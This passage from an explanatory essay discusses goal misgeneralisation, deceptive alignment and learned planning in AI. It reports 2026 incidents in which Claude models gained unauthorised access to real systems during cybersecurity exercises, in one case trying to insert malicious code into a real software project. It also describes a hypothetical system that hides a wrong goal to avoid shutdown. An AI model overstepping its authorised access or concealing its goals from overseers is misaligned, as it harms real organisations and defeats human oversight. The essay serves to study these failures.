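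A system may also learn what people want without acting on it. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she usually met her friends in restaurants. Once the pandemic starts, the assistant knows she would prefer a video call, but it still tries to talk her into going to a restaurant, and what it has learned about her makes it more persuasive.

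*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) discusses an agent that plans with two separate models, one of how the world works and one of which outcomes are good. Improving the first model should make the agent more competent in unfamiliar situations, but if the second model is wrong, the agent also gets better at pursuing the wrong goal. General learning therefore helps only if training has also taught the system to adjust what it tries to do as it learns what people want.

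In the worst case, a system could pursue the wrong goal and hide it. Shah and colleagues compare a system that does what its developers intended with one that has a different goal but knows that the developers may shut it down if it behaves badly. Both behave identically during training, so nobody can tell them apart by their behaviour at that stage. The second system needs to understand a good deal about its own situation, so this danger probably does increase with generality.

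The third premise is therefore fairly convincing about how much harm a wrong goal could do, but much less convincing about how likely a system is to have one, because general learning can also make the intended goal easier to find, not just a wrong one easier to pursue.

### Learning, planning and pursuing goals

The 2020 discussion often turned to how inner learning relates to search, which means considering possible actions and choosing among them. Demski distinguished systems that search from systems more like a thermostat, which follows a simple rule to keep a room at the right temperature. He thought thermostat-like systems were less worrying because they do not plan. But he thought an inner learner might be worrying even if it did not search, since it could adapt to new situations and come up with clever behaviour.

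Shah replied that an agent's improvement on slot machines was practically no evidence of search. The properties can in fact occur separately:

| System | Learns from context | Considers possible actions in advance | Behaves as if it had a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | no | no | yes |
| Tic-tac-toe program that tries every continuation | no | yes | yes |
| Transformer that fits new linear functions | yes | no | no, it only predicts |
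| CoinRun agent | no | no evidence | yes |

Conjecture's *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023) argues that we should expect inner learning from reinforcement learning by default. The conditions it lists closely resemble those DeepMind's researchers proposed in 2018. Even a single maze can meet them, since varying the starting point makes it several tasks. If inner learning were dangerous in itself, almost every reinforcement learning agent would be dangerous.

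Conjecture, an AI safety company, was more worried about planning. Its argument starts from the ideal agent in Ortega and colleagues' theory, which weighs all the tasks it might be facing. An agent could approximate this with a form of planning in which it imagines a few likely situations, predicts what each action would lead to in each of them, and chooses the action that works best overall. Conjecture conceded that agents might instead learn shortcuts that give similar answers, and called its own evidence weak.

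By late 2026 there was little doubt that general learners can plan, as GPT-6 Astra did in unfamiliar games. Planning is not evidence that a model has goals of its own, because it may be planning how to do what somebody asked.

Goal misgeneralisation doesn't require planning either. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, it occurs when a system could achieve the intended goal but its behaviour looks like a competent attempt at something else. The system doesn't need an internal representation of a goal or anything like a desire.

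### A simulated exercise with real targets

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The developers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found that the models tended to discount evidence that their surroundings were real, and that they pursued the exercise recklessly.

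This could be a case of task identification. A model may have identified its task as a simulated exercise at the start and then kept to that conclusion. One of Anthropic's tests fits this well. Anthropic took the evidence from the most serious incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, and showed it piece by piece to other copies of that model, without the earlier context. The copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real.

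Other tests fit less well with the idea that Mythos 5 acted mainly because it mistakenly believed its environment was simulated. When Anthropic edited the record of the incident to make it clearer that the environment was real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do real harm, but its actions hardly changed. It had also noted several times that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If the mistaken belief had been the main cause, weakening it should have made more difference.

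The reading better fits a different model, Claude Opus 4.7, which identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

Further evidence comes from a separate incident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Mythos 5's cybersecurity skills with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project, though AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real harm.

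Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied the model in simulated versions of the same test. The model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated, which fits the idea that it was persisting with a task it had identified. But it frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. This is evidence against the idea, though not conclusive, because a model's answer to a direct question may differ from what it assumes during a task. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

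These incidents may be closer to CoinRun. If the targets in a model's training exercises were always simulated, finishing by any means would have worked as well in training as finishing without harming anybody. This is only a hypothesis, and Anthropic could not identify a single root cause. In the four incidents it assessed in September, Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned exercise.

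Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that could not be solved within its permitted limits. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Less general learning seems unlikely to explain the improvement. Anthropic's experiments suggest that additional alignment training may explain part of it, since that training made models less prone to biased reasoning. However, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their lower rate may not carry over to real targets.
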